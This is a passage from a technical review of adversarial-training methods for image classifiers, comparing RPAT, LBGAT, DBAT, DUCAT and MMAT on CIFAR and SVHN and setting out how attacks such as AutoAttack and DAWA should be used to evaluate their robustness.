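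Wang and Liu add to this problem by sorting the images by the prediction after the attack, so the failures include images that the network had already misclassified before it. These make up about a third of the failures, given the reported accuracies of 82.92% on clean images and 50.61% under PGD-20. The type of alteration and the type of training also change together. Testing the adversarially trained network with random noise would have separated the two, and comparing images with equal initial leads would have tested the over-learning claim more directly.

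### Asking for proportional change

Wang and Liu's remedy, robust perception adversarial training (RPAT), asks the logits to change in proportion to the perturbation. An image a quarter of the way to its attacked version should show a quarter of the total change. For an intermediate image $\tilde{x} = x + \alpha(x' - x)$, the loss is

$$L(f(x'), y) + \lambda \, \mathrm{MSE}\left( \frac{z(\tilde{x}) - z(x)}{\alpha},\; \frac{z(x') - z(\tilde{x})}{1 - \alpha} \right)$$

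where $z$ gives the logits and MSE is the mean squared difference. The first term is standard adversarial training. The second compares the rate of change before the intermediate image with the rate after it. Wang and Liu use λ = 1 and α = 0.5, which puts the intermediate image at the midpoint.

In an invented two-class example, the output changes quickly at first and then levels off:

| Point | Distance | "Cat" logit | "Dog" logit | Lead |
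|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Midpoint | 4/255 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Attacked image | 8/255 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

1. In the first half, the logits change by −1.6 and +0.8. Dividing by 0.5 gives −3.2 and +1.6.
2. In the second half, they change by −0.4 and +0.2, which gives −0.8 and +0.4.
3. The two rates differ by 2.4 and 1.2, so the penalty is (5.76 + 1.44)/2 = 3.6.

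The cross-entropy on the attacked image is only 0.31, so the penalty dominates this update. The penalty would be zero if the midpoint logits were the averages of the logits at the two ends, 3.0 and 0.5.

The example also shows that the term can shrink or enlarge a margin. If the lead kept shrinking at its second-half rate, it would reach zero at about 14.7/255. On a straight line through the same end points, it would reach zero at 10.7/255, so the term would pull the boundary in. If the midpoint lead were 3.4 instead, the lead would fall fastest near the edge of the ball and reach zero at 9.7/255. Straightening it would then push the boundary out. RPAT therefore does not push the margin toward any particular size, because, like RAAT's interpolation term, it does not penalize any linear change.

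Wang and Liu prove that if the output changes in proportion to α at every α, it has no curvature along the perturbation. However, training checks proportionality only at the midpoint, so an S-shaped curve symmetric about the midpoint also passes.

They added the term to four existing methods, using ResNet-18 and averaging results over three runs. MART is a variant of adversarial training that adds a TRADES-style penalty for misclassified images.

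| Base method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.92% → 83.20% | 46.74% → 48.00% | 56.56% → 58.22% | 25.02% → 24.88% |
| TRADES | 79.67% → 80.02% | 47.62% → 47.47% | 55.39% → 57.50% | 24.51% → 25.05% |
| MART | 77.93% → 75.44% | 46.70% → 47.03% | 49.83% → 50.72% | 25.00% → 25.34% |
| Cons-AT | 83.42% → 84.12% | 47.72% → 48.98% | 58.53% → 60.33% | 25.39% → 26.31% |

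The largest failure is MART on CIFAR-10, which lost 2.49 points of clean accuracy and gained 0.33 points of robustness. The two drops under AutoAttack are small. On TinyImageNet, clean and robust accuracy rose for all four methods. Results under an ℓ2 budget were similarly consistent, with one tiny drop in robustness, so the gains, though small, are too regular to be chance.

The results are weaker evidence for the over-learning account because RPAT applies its penalty to every image, not just the failures, and a general smoothing effect could produce the same improvement. Neither replacing the squared difference with three other measures nor using an earlier layer instead of the logits changed the results much. RAAT, which also weakens some attacks, did about as well from the same baseline.

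### Copying the output of a clean network

Learnable boundary guidance asks for almost the opposite of RPAT. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, train the robust network to give an attacked image the same logits that a second network gives the clean image. The second network sees only clean images. In the full method, LBGAT, the two networks train together:

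$$\mathrm{MSE}\big(z^{r}(x'),\, z^{c}(x)\big) + L\big(f^{c}(x), y\big)$$

Here $r$ marks the robust network and $c$ the clean one. The true label appears only in the clean network's loss. The squared difference updates both networks, so the clean one shifts towards outputs that the robust one can match. A simpler version, BGAT, trains the clean network first and then freezes it.

Suppose the clean network gives a photograph of a dog logits of 3.0 for "dog", 2.5 for "cat" and −4.0 for "truck". Cross-entropy on the attacked photograph would keep pushing the "dog" logit further above the other two without limit. LBGAT instead trains the model towards a lead of 0.5 over "cat" and 7.0 over "truck", and penalises larger leads as well as smaller ones. This may limit excess margin, most strongly between classes that resemble each other. But a well-trained clean network is confident about most of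 its training images, so most of the target leads are probably large.

Cui and colleagues tested LBGAT with WRN-34-10. The first LBGAT row uses guidance alone, and the second adds the TRADES penalty.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, weight 6 | 84.92% | 52.64% | 56.50% | 26.87% |
| LBGAT | 88.22% | 52.86% | 70.03% | 27.05% |
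| LBGAT with TRADES penalty, weight 6 | 81.98% | 53.14% | 60.43% | 29.34% |

On CIFAR-100, guidance alone added 13.53 points of clean accuracy, far more than any gain from RPAT, with no loss of robustness. CIFAR-100 has many similar classes, so information about which classes resemble each other should help more there.

Restoring the usual cross-entropy for the robust network barely changed clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but lowered accuracy under PGD-20 from 57.55% to 55.50%. Matching probabilities instead of logits lowered PGD-20 accuracy less, to 56.10%. Al-Najjar and colleagues, whose method also copies a clean network, likewise found that matching logits worked better than matching probabilities on CIFAR-10, by 1.62 points of clean accuracy and 1.10 points under AutoAttack. Their method also made clean accuracy more even across the ten classes, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points compared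 with 9.4 for standard adversarial training.

LBGAT raises clean accuracy even though it requires the attacked image's logits to equal a clean image's logits, which is the consistency that Wang and Liu blame for the trade-off. MMAT also trains the model to match a teacher's logits, but it uses clean images and a robust teacher. In all these methods, where the target comes from may matter more than how steadily the output changes inside the ball.

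Results on CIFAR may not carry over to other datasets. On SVHN, Levi and Kontorovich (2024), in *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training*, list LBGAT's accuracy as 63.38% under PGD but only 40.83% under AutoAttack, below the 49.50% for TRADES.

### Splitting every class in two

Levi and Kontorovich drop the requirement that an image and its attacked version share a class. Their method, double boundary adversarial training (DBAT), gives a ten-class network twenty outputs. A clean image of a cat keeps the label "cat", and an attacked one gets the new label "attacked cat". They expected two simple regions to be easier to learn than one complicated region containing both clean and attacked images.

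DBAT also needs a different attack, because the easiest way for an ordinary attack to change the output from "cat" may be to change it to "attacked cat". For each image, DBAT picks a random target from the 18 outputs that belong to other classes and runs PGD towards it. It then trains on the clean and attacked images with equal weight.

The theoretical argument compares bounds on how much worse a classifier may do on new data than on its training data. For $k$ classes and $n$ training examples, the bound grows with

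$$\sqrt{\frac{V + \ln(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $V$ measures the complexity of each class's region and δ is the chance that the bound fails. Splitting doubles $k$ but may halve $V$. With $V$ = 1,000, $k$ = 10 and δ = 0.05, the numerator falls from about 1,005 to 506, so the bound shrinks by 29%. Everything depends on the assumption that each half is much simpler than the whole. The argument also assumes perturbations fixed in advance, whereas real attacks respond to the network, and Levi and Kontorovich acknowledge both this and the difference between ordinary and adversarial loss.

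At test time, DBAT maps the twenty outputs back to ten. Each class's score is the larger of its two outputs, and DBAT predicts the class with the highest score. If the largest output is the one for "attacked cat", the prediction is "cat".

With WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10, DBAT reached 95.01% clean accuracy, 0.42 points below an ordinarily trained network. It reached 96.86% on SVHN, the same as ordinary training, and 75.18% on CIFAR-100, about 4 points below ordinary training.

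### Dummy classes

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, also double the outputs but don't completely separate clean and attacked images. They first observed that four adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks mostly fail on the same CIFAR-10 images. For over 80% of test images, either all four networks withstood PGD-10 or none did, and the attack always succeeded on up to 40% of images. They took this as evidence that requiring the original label is too strict. But the networks shared an architecture and a training set, so images that are simply hard to classify would produce the same overlap.

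DUCAT pairs each class with a *dummy class* and splits a clean image's label between the two. A clean image of a cat has a target of 0.75 for "cat" and 0.25 for "dummy cat". The label of an attacked cat image can also be split, but in the preferred setting the target is entirely "dummy cat". As in DBAT, either output maps to the final answer "cat".

The split label replaced an earlier scheme that labelled clean images only "cat" and attacked ones only "dummy cat". Under that scheme, the network learned to recognise the training attack, so it did very well under PGD-10 but collapsed under AutoAttack. Starting DUCAT too early causes the same problem. On CIFAR-10, it starts at epoch 105 of 130, after a long period of standard adversarial training, and starting it five epochs earlier opened a gap of up to 20 points between accuracy under PGD-10 and under AutoAttack.

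With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adding DUCAT to standard adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 88.81% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 58.61%. Adding it to TRADES lowered clean accuracy by 1.93 points and raised robustness by only 0.55. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the TRADES attack, which may produce less suitable examples for the dummy classes.

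### Attacking the mapping

An increase of nearly 12 points under AutoAttack would be remarkable, but AutoAttack in its usual form doesn't aim at the mapped prediction. It tries to push the true class's logit below the largest other logit. Against a network with paired classes, it can do that by raising the true class's own partner. A successful attack must make some output from a different class exceed both members of the pair:

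$$\max(z_y,\, z_{y+K}) - \max_{i \notin \{y,\, y+K\}} z_i < 0$$

Here $K$ is the original number of classes, and output $y + K$ is the partner of class $y$.

Suppose an attacked cat has logits of 1.0 for "cat", 3.0 for "dummy cat" and 2.0 for "dog", with every other output lower. Under the usual objective, the attack has succeeded, because the "cat" logit is 2.0 below the highest. But the mapping turns "dummy cat" into "cat", so the final answer is still "cat". To change it, the attack must raise "dog" above "dummy cat", and lowering "cat" further doesn't help.

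Levi and Kontorovich did attack the mapping. They ran AutoAttack against DBAT with three levels of knowledge:

| Attacker | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the mapping | 50.31% | 23.16% | 56.60% |
| Guesses the mapping | 47.82% | 20.87% | 48.58% |
| Knows the mapping | 40.08% | 18.17% | 40.49% |

They consider the last attacker unrealistic, since a defender can keep the mapping private or change it at any time, but they use it for their main results. This is the right choice because the mapping is one line of code with a few plausible forms, and replacing the maximum with a sum or a mean left robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 within 0.3 points of 40.08%.

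DBAT's accuracy under the full attack is 40.08%, compared with 51.52% for standard adversarial training in the same comparison, but its clean accuracy is almost 10 points higher. When attacked images get eight times the weight of clean ones, DBAT has 92.56% clean accuracy and 45.91% under the full attack. Two general additions, averaging the network's weights and masking patches of the training images, account for 2.21 points of the default version's clean accuracy and 3.55 points of its robustness. The default version scores 54.61% under PGD, and the large drop to 40.08% under the full attack suggests that its extra classes partly fit the attack it trained on. Other strong attacks might lower its accuracy further.

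Wang and colleagues didn't test an attack on DUCAT's mapping. They assume the attacker knows the network's structure, parameters and gradients but not the mapping, and note that a defender could shuffle the order of the dummy classes. Someone who has the network could probably recover the pairs by attacking a few images from each class and seeing which dummy class's output increases. The closest test they ran was PGD-10 aimed at one random class per image. It was weaker than the ordinary attack, leaving 70.23% robust accuracy instead of 65.10%, as expected, since a random class is seldom the easiest to reach.

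Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, supplied the missing test. DAWA lowers both members of the true pair at once and puts more effort into whichever is ahead. The weight on the true class is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-c(z_y - z_{y+K})}}$$

and its partner gets the rest. With $c$ = 2, close to the best value they found, the cat example above gives "cat" a weight of 0.02 and "dummy cat" 0.98. The full version runs for 1,000 steps and also tries specific target classes. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, it gave these results:

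| Method with DUCAT added | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Full DAWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.81% | 58.61% | 29.52% |
| MART | 80.65% | 50.18% | 39.83% |
| Cons-AT | 89.51% | 57.18% | 31.32% |

DUCAT's apparent gain in robustness was a measurement error. Standard adversarial training without dummy classes has 46.74% accuracy under AutoAttack, so adding them lowered robustness by about 17 points and raised clean accuracy by about 6. A chart in the same paper gives 26.42% for the full attack instead of 29.52%, but the conclusion is the same. DAWA lowered the accuracy of the first network in the table more in three steps than AutoAttack did in 4,900.

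Yu and colleagues tested only DUCAT, so DBAT's 40.08% has not been checked against DAWA. Attacking through a maximum may be weaker because the gradient reaches only the larger of the two outputs at each step, whereas DAWA worked better when it lowered both. Levi and Kontorovich partly addressed this by repeating their evaluation with a smooth substitute for the maximum, which changed the results by no more than about 0.2 points.

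Margin measurements on these networks need the same care. If a search such as DeepFool stops when the largest of the twenty outputs changes, it may stop at the border between "cat" and "attacked cat". Crossing that border doesn't change the final answer, so the search would underestimate the margin and could hide an excess. The search has to continue until the mapped class changes.

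## Testing a compact-boundary model against standard attacks

Robust accuracy under one attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because another attack may succeed on images where the first one failed. The overestimate is likely to be larger for a network with a compact boundary. Suppose a weak attack needs a budget 25% larger than an image's margin to succeed. At ε = 8/255, it fails on every image with a margin between 6.4/255 and 8/255, even though these images are not robust. A method that aims for margins of about ε puts more images near this range than one that leaves a large surplus.

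### What each attack tests

Liang and colleagues tested MMAT with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), PGD-20, PGD with the Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss, and AutoAttack. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) built AutoAttack from four attacks with fixed settings, so nobody has to tune them for each new defence.

| Attack | Steps per image | Aim |
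|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | Raise the cross-entropy |
| PGD-20 | 20 | Raise the cross-entropy |
| PGD with CW loss | As for PGD | Raise the strongest wrong logit above the correct one |
| AutoAttack: APGD-CE | 100 | Raise the cross-entropy with an adaptive step size |
| AutoAttack: targeted APGD-DLR | 100 for each of 9 classes | Raise one chosen logit above the correct one |
| AutoAttack: targeted FAB | 100 for each of 9 classes | Find the nearest border with one chosen class |
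| AutoAttack: Square | Up to 5,000 queries | Change random squares of the image, without using gradients |

APGD is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it.

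FGSM mainly tests whether the loss is close to linear inside the ball. If the loss bends, a single full-size step can overshoot the adversarial examples. Training on FGSM's own examples can produce this kind of loss. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), WRN-28-10 networks trained this way at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 had 84.89% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under AutoAttack. At 4/255, the same method gave 61.58% under attack.

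PGD-20 takes smaller steps, so it can follow a curved loss, but it depends on the cross-entropy gradient:

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k \neq y} p_k(x)\,\big(\nabla_x z_k(x) - \nabla_x z_y(x)\big)$$

PGD pushes the image towards every wrong class at once, in proportion to each class's probability. These probabilities depend on the scale of the logits, although the decision boundary does not. A network can therefore weaken PGD by making its logits very large or very small, without becoming more robust.

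### Logit scale and masked gradients

Suppose a model's four largest logits for an image of a cat are 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 each for "truck" and "ship". The probability of "dog" is then about 0.12, which gives PGD a useful gradient. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change any prediction or margin, but the probability of "dog" falls to about $e^{-200}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then zero for every colour value, so PGD stays where it started.

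Very small logits cause a different problem. Suppose "cat" has a logit of 0.3, "dog" 0.2 and the other eight classes 0. "Dog" is the closest rival but gets only 13% of the total weight in the gradient, so the attack mostly pushes the input toward eight classes that are harder to reach. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises the weight of "dog" to 48%.

The CW loss avoids most of this by using only the difference between the strongest wrong logit and the correct one. Croce and Hein also wanted a loss that stays the same when the logits are rescaled, so they divided by another difference between logits. For a target class $t$, their difference of logits ratio (DLR) is

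$$-\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}(z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})}$$

where $\pi_1$ is the class with the highest logit, $\pi_3$ the third highest and $\pi_4$ the fourth. In the first example, with "dog" as the target, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. It's still −0.5 after multiplying the logits by 100.

The choice of attack loss can decide how robust a model appears. Croce and Hein tested a published CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% clean accuracy. It still classified 79.67% of the images correctly under APGD with the cross-entropy loss, but only 41.16% with the targeted DLR loss.

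An attack can also fail because the network's gradients are misleading, whatever loss it uses, so AutoAttack includes Square, which doesn't use gradients. On another network in the same study, targeted DLR left 32.34% robust accuracy, FAB fooled no images and Square left 20.44%. When an attack without gradients beats attacks with full access to the network, the gradients are probably masked.

FAB and Square, the last two attacks in AutoAttack, add very little against ordinary adversarially trained networks. In *Less is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) ran AutoAttack one part at a time on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. On three adversarially trained networks, FAB and Square together raised the success rate by at most 0.2 points and roughly quadrupled the running time. On a fourth network, which relied on obscured gradients, Square raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5%.

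### MMAT, HAT and TRADES under four attacks

Liang and colleagues compared six methods using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, all at 8/255:

| Method | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | CW loss | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.50% | 57.34% | 52.69% | 49.23% | 47.67% |
| TRADES | 81.57% | 56.72% | 52.90% | 49.41% | 48.33% |
| MART | 81.39% | 59.68% | 55.33% | 49.91% | 48.03% |
| LBGAT | 85.28% | 56.75% | 52.10% | 48.81% | 47.29% |
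| HAT | 85.95% | 61.10% | 52.49% | 48.73% | 47.28% |
| MMAT | 85.32% | 59.78% | 55.58% | 50.33% | 48.49% |

MMAT's lead over TRADES shrinks with each stronger attack, from 3.06 points under FGSM to 2.68 under PGD-20, 0.92 under the CW loss and 0.16 under AutoAttack, or 16 images out of 10,000. Most of the lead disappears between PGD-20 and the CW loss, where only the loss function changes. MMAT loses 5.25 points at that step and MART loses 5.42, while the other four methods lose between 3.29 and 3.76.

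MMAT and MART both train with the boosted cross-entropy, which also penalises the strongest wrong class. This shared loss is a likely reason PGD-20 overstates their robustness more than that of the other methods, but comparing whole methods can't isolate the loss's effect. Testing the MMAT variant trained with ordinary cross-entropy under the CW loss and AutoAttack would be more informative.

HAT has the highest accuracy under FGSM and the lowest under AutoAttack. Its accuracy drops 8.61 points from FGSM to PGD-20, about twice as much as that of any other method except standard adversarial training and LBGAT, which each drop 4.65 points. The helper examples may cause this larger drop because they train the network to change its prediction just outside the ball. The network's output may then have to bend more sharply near the edge, and FGSM handles such bends badly because it takes only one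 step.

On SVHN, the order of MMAT and TRADES reverses:

| Method | Clean | PGD-20 | CW loss | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 91.25% | 60.83% | 56.16% | 53.44% |
| HAT | 92.88% | 61.65% | 55.27% | 51.06% |
| MMAT | 93.45% | 62.20% | 55.35% | 52.13% |

MMAT leads TRADES by 1.37 points under PGD-20 but trails it by 1.31 under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy is 2.20 points higher, so it may still be the better choice for some uses, but it doesn't improve both clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack.

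Liang and colleagues also attacked each network with examples made on another. MMAT's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.90% to 65.64% under these transferred attacks, compared with 55.58% under direct PGD-20. Lower accuracy under transferred attacks than under direct ones would have been a sign of severe masking. The results rule out only the worst cases of masking, since direct PGD-20 still overstates MMAT's robustness.

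The HAT results depend on who trained the network. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report 84.90% clean accuracy and 49.08% under AutoAttack. The version that Liang and colleagues trained had 1.05 points higher clean accuracy (85.95%) but was 1.80 points less accurate under AutoAttack (47.28%). On SVHN, their version scored lower on both measures, by 0.20 points on clean accuracy and 1.77 points under AutoAttack.

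HAT beats MMAT under AutoAttack by 0.59 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.70 on SVHN with the original figures, but loses by 1.21 and 1.07 with the rerun. Neither comparison settles which method is better, because the original figures come from a different training setup and the rerun may not have suited HAT. A fair comparison would need to tune each method for the same number of epochs and plot clean against robust accuracy over a range of settings.

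### Why MMA, GAIRAT and MAIL collapse

Wang and Liu list much lower AutoAttack scores for three methods that treat images near the boundary differently from other images. Their baseline is standard adversarial training with the network's weights averaged over training. All the networks are PreActResNet-18, a close variant of ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
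|---|---|---|
| Standard, averaged weights | 83.50% | 49.89% |
| MMA | 85.50% | 37.20% |
| GAIRAT | 78.70% | 37.70% |
| MAIL | 79.50% | 39.60% |

The three low scores match those that Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) report in *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*. They trained each network three times without averaging its weights. Standard adversarial training reached 48.0% in the same experiments, so MMA scored 10.8 points lower, GAIRAT 10.3 and MAIL 8.4. These differences are far too large to be random variation between runs. MMA gained 3.9 points of clean accuracy, but GAIRAT and MAIL lost clean accuracy as well.

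Kanai and colleagues attribute the collapses to small logit margins. They plotted the logit margins of attacked training images and found two peaks after standard adversarial training, one near zero for difficult images and one at large margins for easy images. After MMA, GAIRAT, MAIL or MART training, there was only one sharp peak, near zero. Weighting difficult images more and easy images less had reduced the margins of the easy images without increasing those of the difficult ones.

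A small logit margin is dangerous only if the logits change quickly enough to reverse it inside the ball. Kanai and colleagues therefore flag an image as potentially misclassified if

$$\phi(x) < \varepsilon \Big( \max_k \lVert \nabla_x z_k(x) \rVert_1 + \lVert \nabla_x z_y(x) \rVert_1 \Big)$$

If both gradient terms are 10 and the perturbation size is 8/255, the right-hand side is 0.63, so the rule flags an image with a logit margin of 0.5 but not one with a margin of 1. The rule flagged more images for most of the methods that weight images by importance than for standard adversarial training. It gives an estimate rather than a guarantee, as do Wu and Yu's lower bounds.

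Direct evidence links GAIRAT's false PGD score to the scale of its logits. When *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* multiplied the logits by 10 during the attack only, robust accuracy under PGD-20 was 43.89%, compared with the published 53.76%. The same multiplication made attacks on standard adversarial training and FAT less effective. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training*, which introduced GAIRAT, acknowledges that the method resists PGD better than some other attacks.

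MMA seems to have a different problem. Croce and Hein tested the MMA network with a cap of 32/255, for which Ding and colleagues had reported 47.18% at 8/255:

| Attack on MMA | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 50.12% |
| Untargeted APGD-DLR | 50.26% |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 41.74% |
| Targeted FAB | 42.47% |
| Square | 55.53% |
| All of AutoAttack | 41.44% |

Untargeted DLR is unaffected by logit scale, yet it did no better than cross-entropy. Attacking each wrong class separately lowered MMA's accuracy by a further 8.52 points, compared with 1.75 for a network that Mądry and colleagues trained. An untargeted attack on MMA probably moves toward one wrong class and misses another that it could have reached. This is plausible if several wrong logits are close to the correct one, as the small logit margins suggest.

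*Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* (2024) offers another possible explanation for the weakness, which is that MMA sets no minimum distance between its adversarial examples and the boundary. MMA trains on points where two classes have nearly equal logits, so this explanation is compatible with small logit margins. Neither study removes the other's suspected cause to see whether the weakness remains.

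Kanai and colleagues tested their explanation with a new method, SOVR. It keeps cross-entropy for most images, but for the 40% with the smallest logit margins it uses a loss that separately pushes the correct logit up and every wrong logit down. On CIFAR-10, SOVR raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.0% to 49.4% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. Training harder on difficult images can therefore help if the method doesn't weaken training on easy ones. This qualifies the evidence from Lee and colleagues, who made networks more robust by removing the hardest images, though the two groups define difficulty differently.

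### Stronger attacks from 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack is still the usual test, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the standard tool on RobustBench. New general-purpose attacks mostly make testing faster. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) start APGD with cross-entropy and then switch to untargeted DLR. On a robust WRN-28-10 for CIFAR-10, their best version left 67.44% accuracy after 275 seconds, while targeted APGD left 67.29% after 1,938 seconds. Combining the two attacks lowered accuracy only to 67.25%.

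Al-Najjar and Jelasity also cite MOS-Attack, a 2025 method that optimises several losses at once. Their own results illustrate that a better general attack may change an ordinary adversarially trained network's score by only a few hundredths of a point.

Attacks designed for a specific defence can lower its measured robust accuracy much more than standard attacks do. DAWA, for example, roughly halved the robust accuracy that AutoAttack had measured for DUCAT. Another defence, MeanSparse, removes small variations from a network's internal features. RobustBench's CIFAR-100 leaderboard lists its robust accuracy as 44.78% under standard AutoAttack but 42.25% under an adapted version, which uses a smooth approximation of the step that blocks gradients.

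### A test protocol

A checklist by Carlini and others, summarised in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), recommends running a diverse set of attacks, including adaptive ones, and checking that each has converged. A compact-boundary model also needs tests that can distinguish a smaller excess margin from a loss of robustness. The tests below start with those most likely to expose a serious error.

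1. Run all of AutoAttack on the full test set at the stated ε, and report the result of each part. If targeted DLR is much stronger than APGD-CE, as it was for MMA, PGD results for that network are unreliable. If Square fools images that survived every gradient-based attack, suspect masking. AutoAttack costs about 100 times as much as PGD-20, according to Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*. Their own attack gave comparable results in 3% of AutoAttack's time, which makes it suitable for checks during development.

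2. Design an *adaptive attack*, one that uses knowledge of the defence. HAT and MMAT add nothing to the network at test time, so AutoAttack already attacks the complete model. For MMAT, repeat PGD with the logits multiplied by a range of factors, since its results depend strongly on the loss. For HAT, give extra restarts to attacks aimed at the helper example's label, because training places the border with that class just outside the ball. This matters most on CIFAR-100, where AutoAttack tries only 9 of the 99 wrong classes. For a defence with extra components, the attack must include them. *MixedNUTS* (2024), which combines a robust classifier with an accurate one, therefore uses a version of AutoAttack strengthened for that combination.

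3. Repeat the attack at budgets below and above ε, such as 2, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12 and 16/255. An adversarial example found at a smaller budget also counts at every larger one, so later runs need to attack only the surviving images. Add one run at 128/255 as a check on the attack itself. At that budget, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so true robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 can't exceed 10%. A higher score means that the attack is failing.

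4. Test other norms, starting with ℓ2 at 0.5. The ℓ∞ ball at 8/255 contains every perturbation with an ℓ2 length of up to 0.031, but only some of those up to 0.5. Pang and colleagues cite evidence that robustness to one norm can come at the expense of another, and that ℓ∞-robust networks can fail on small rotations and shifts. Compare the new method with its baseline under each test, since both may do badly.

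5. Train each method with several random seeds. In experiments by Wang and colleagues with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation between runs under AutoAttack was between 0.17 and 0.37 points. If it is 0.3, two methods with three runs each must differ by about 0.7 points to pass a t-test at the 5% level. MMAT's lead of 0.16 over TRADES would need about 28 runs per method to be twice its standard error.

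6. Choose checkpoints on images held out from the training set, and run AutoAttack on the test set only once, after the choice is final. Kanai and colleagues and Liang and colleagues both used robust accuracy on the test images to choose checkpoints. For MMAT on CIFAR-10, the chosen checkpoint had 55.58% under PGD-20 and the last one 55.14%, a larger difference than its lead under AutoAttack. Wang and Liu chose by PGD-20 so that AutoAttack played no part in the choice, which removes one source of bias. But if a method masks gradients, PGD-20 may favour the checkpoint with the most masking.

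The images in the sixth step have to be chosen before training, although this choice affects the result less than a broken attack would. Rerunning a baseline is also better than copying its score. In one CIFAR-100 table in Wang and colleagues, MAIL scores 22.44% under AutoAttack and GAIRAT scores 17.54%. In another, which is for a slightly different architecture and has figures from other papers, GAIRAT leads with 19.80% to MAIL's 16.70%.

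### Why budgets above ε matter most

A method that removes excess margin changes the network mainly at distances the usual test doesn't measure. Suppose it moves the boundary from 18/255 to 10/255 away from an image. The image is robust at ε = 8/255 before and after the change, so the usual test shows no loss. At 12/255, the image is robust only before the change. If many images are like this, the method appears to preserve robustness at ε but greatly reduces it at 12/255.

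Robust accuracy above ε therefore helps check whether the method works as intended. Compared with standard adversarial training, a compact-boundary network should have similar accuracy at 8/255 and lower accuracy at 12/255 and 16/255. If its accuracy at the larger budgets is just as high, the method has not reduced the surplus in the nearest direction, and any gain in clean accuracy must have another source, possibly smaller margins in other directions.

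Networks with similar robust accuracy at ε can differ considerably at larger perturbations. In the AutoAttack results of Xu and colleagues, standard adversarial training and TRADES differed by about one point at 8/255 but by almost four points at 12/255.

MMAT should show a different pattern, because it trains images near the boundary at 5/255 and those far from it at 15/255. If these budgets work as designed, it should do well at 4/255 and 12/255, with its main losses between 5/255 and 8/255. Liang and colleagues tested only at 8/255, where gains on one group can hide losses on the other. HAT also lacks results for a single network at several sizes, since its results at 8/255 and 12/255 have different clean accuracies and so come from separate networks.

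The slope of the curve near ε also shows how much the score depends on the strength of the attack. If robust accuracy falls by 4 points between 8/255 and 9/255, an attack that needs 10% less budget to fool the same images will lower the score at 8/255 by about 3.6 points. A network with a larger surplus would lose less, so a compact-boundary model's robust accuracy is likely to fall further when attacks improve or when the attacker's budget is slightly larger than planned.

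## Counting the accuracy cost and choosing between methods

A network is the better choice if it has both higher clean accuracy and higher robust accuracy than another. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Liang and colleagues, MMAT has higher clean accuracy than standard adversarial training and TRADES, and higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack. But HAT has higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy than MMAT, so choosing between them depends on how much each kind of accuracy matters.

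### The mean and the natural-robustness ratio

Wang and colleagues and Wang and Liu both rank methods by two combined scores. If $c$ is clean accuracy and $r$ is accuracy under AutoAttack, these are

$$\text{mean} = \frac{c + r}{2}, \qquad \text{natural-robustness ratio} = \frac{2cr}{c + r}$$

For the ResNet-18 networks that Liang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the scores are:

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack | Mean | Natural-robustness ratio |
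|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.50% | 47.67% | 65.59 | 60.69 |
| TRADES | 81.57% | 48.33% | 64.95 | 60.70 |
| HAT | 85.95% | 47.28% | 66.62 | 61.00 |
| MMAT | 85.32% | 48.49% | 66.91 | 61.84 |

Both scores put MMAT first and HAT second, but they rank the other two differently. Standard adversarial training leads TRADES by 0.64 on the mean and trails it by less than 0.01 on the ratio. The mean weights clean and robust accuracy equally. In the ratio, a point of robust accuracy counts $(c/r)^2$ times as much as a point of clean accuracy, or about three times as much for these networks.

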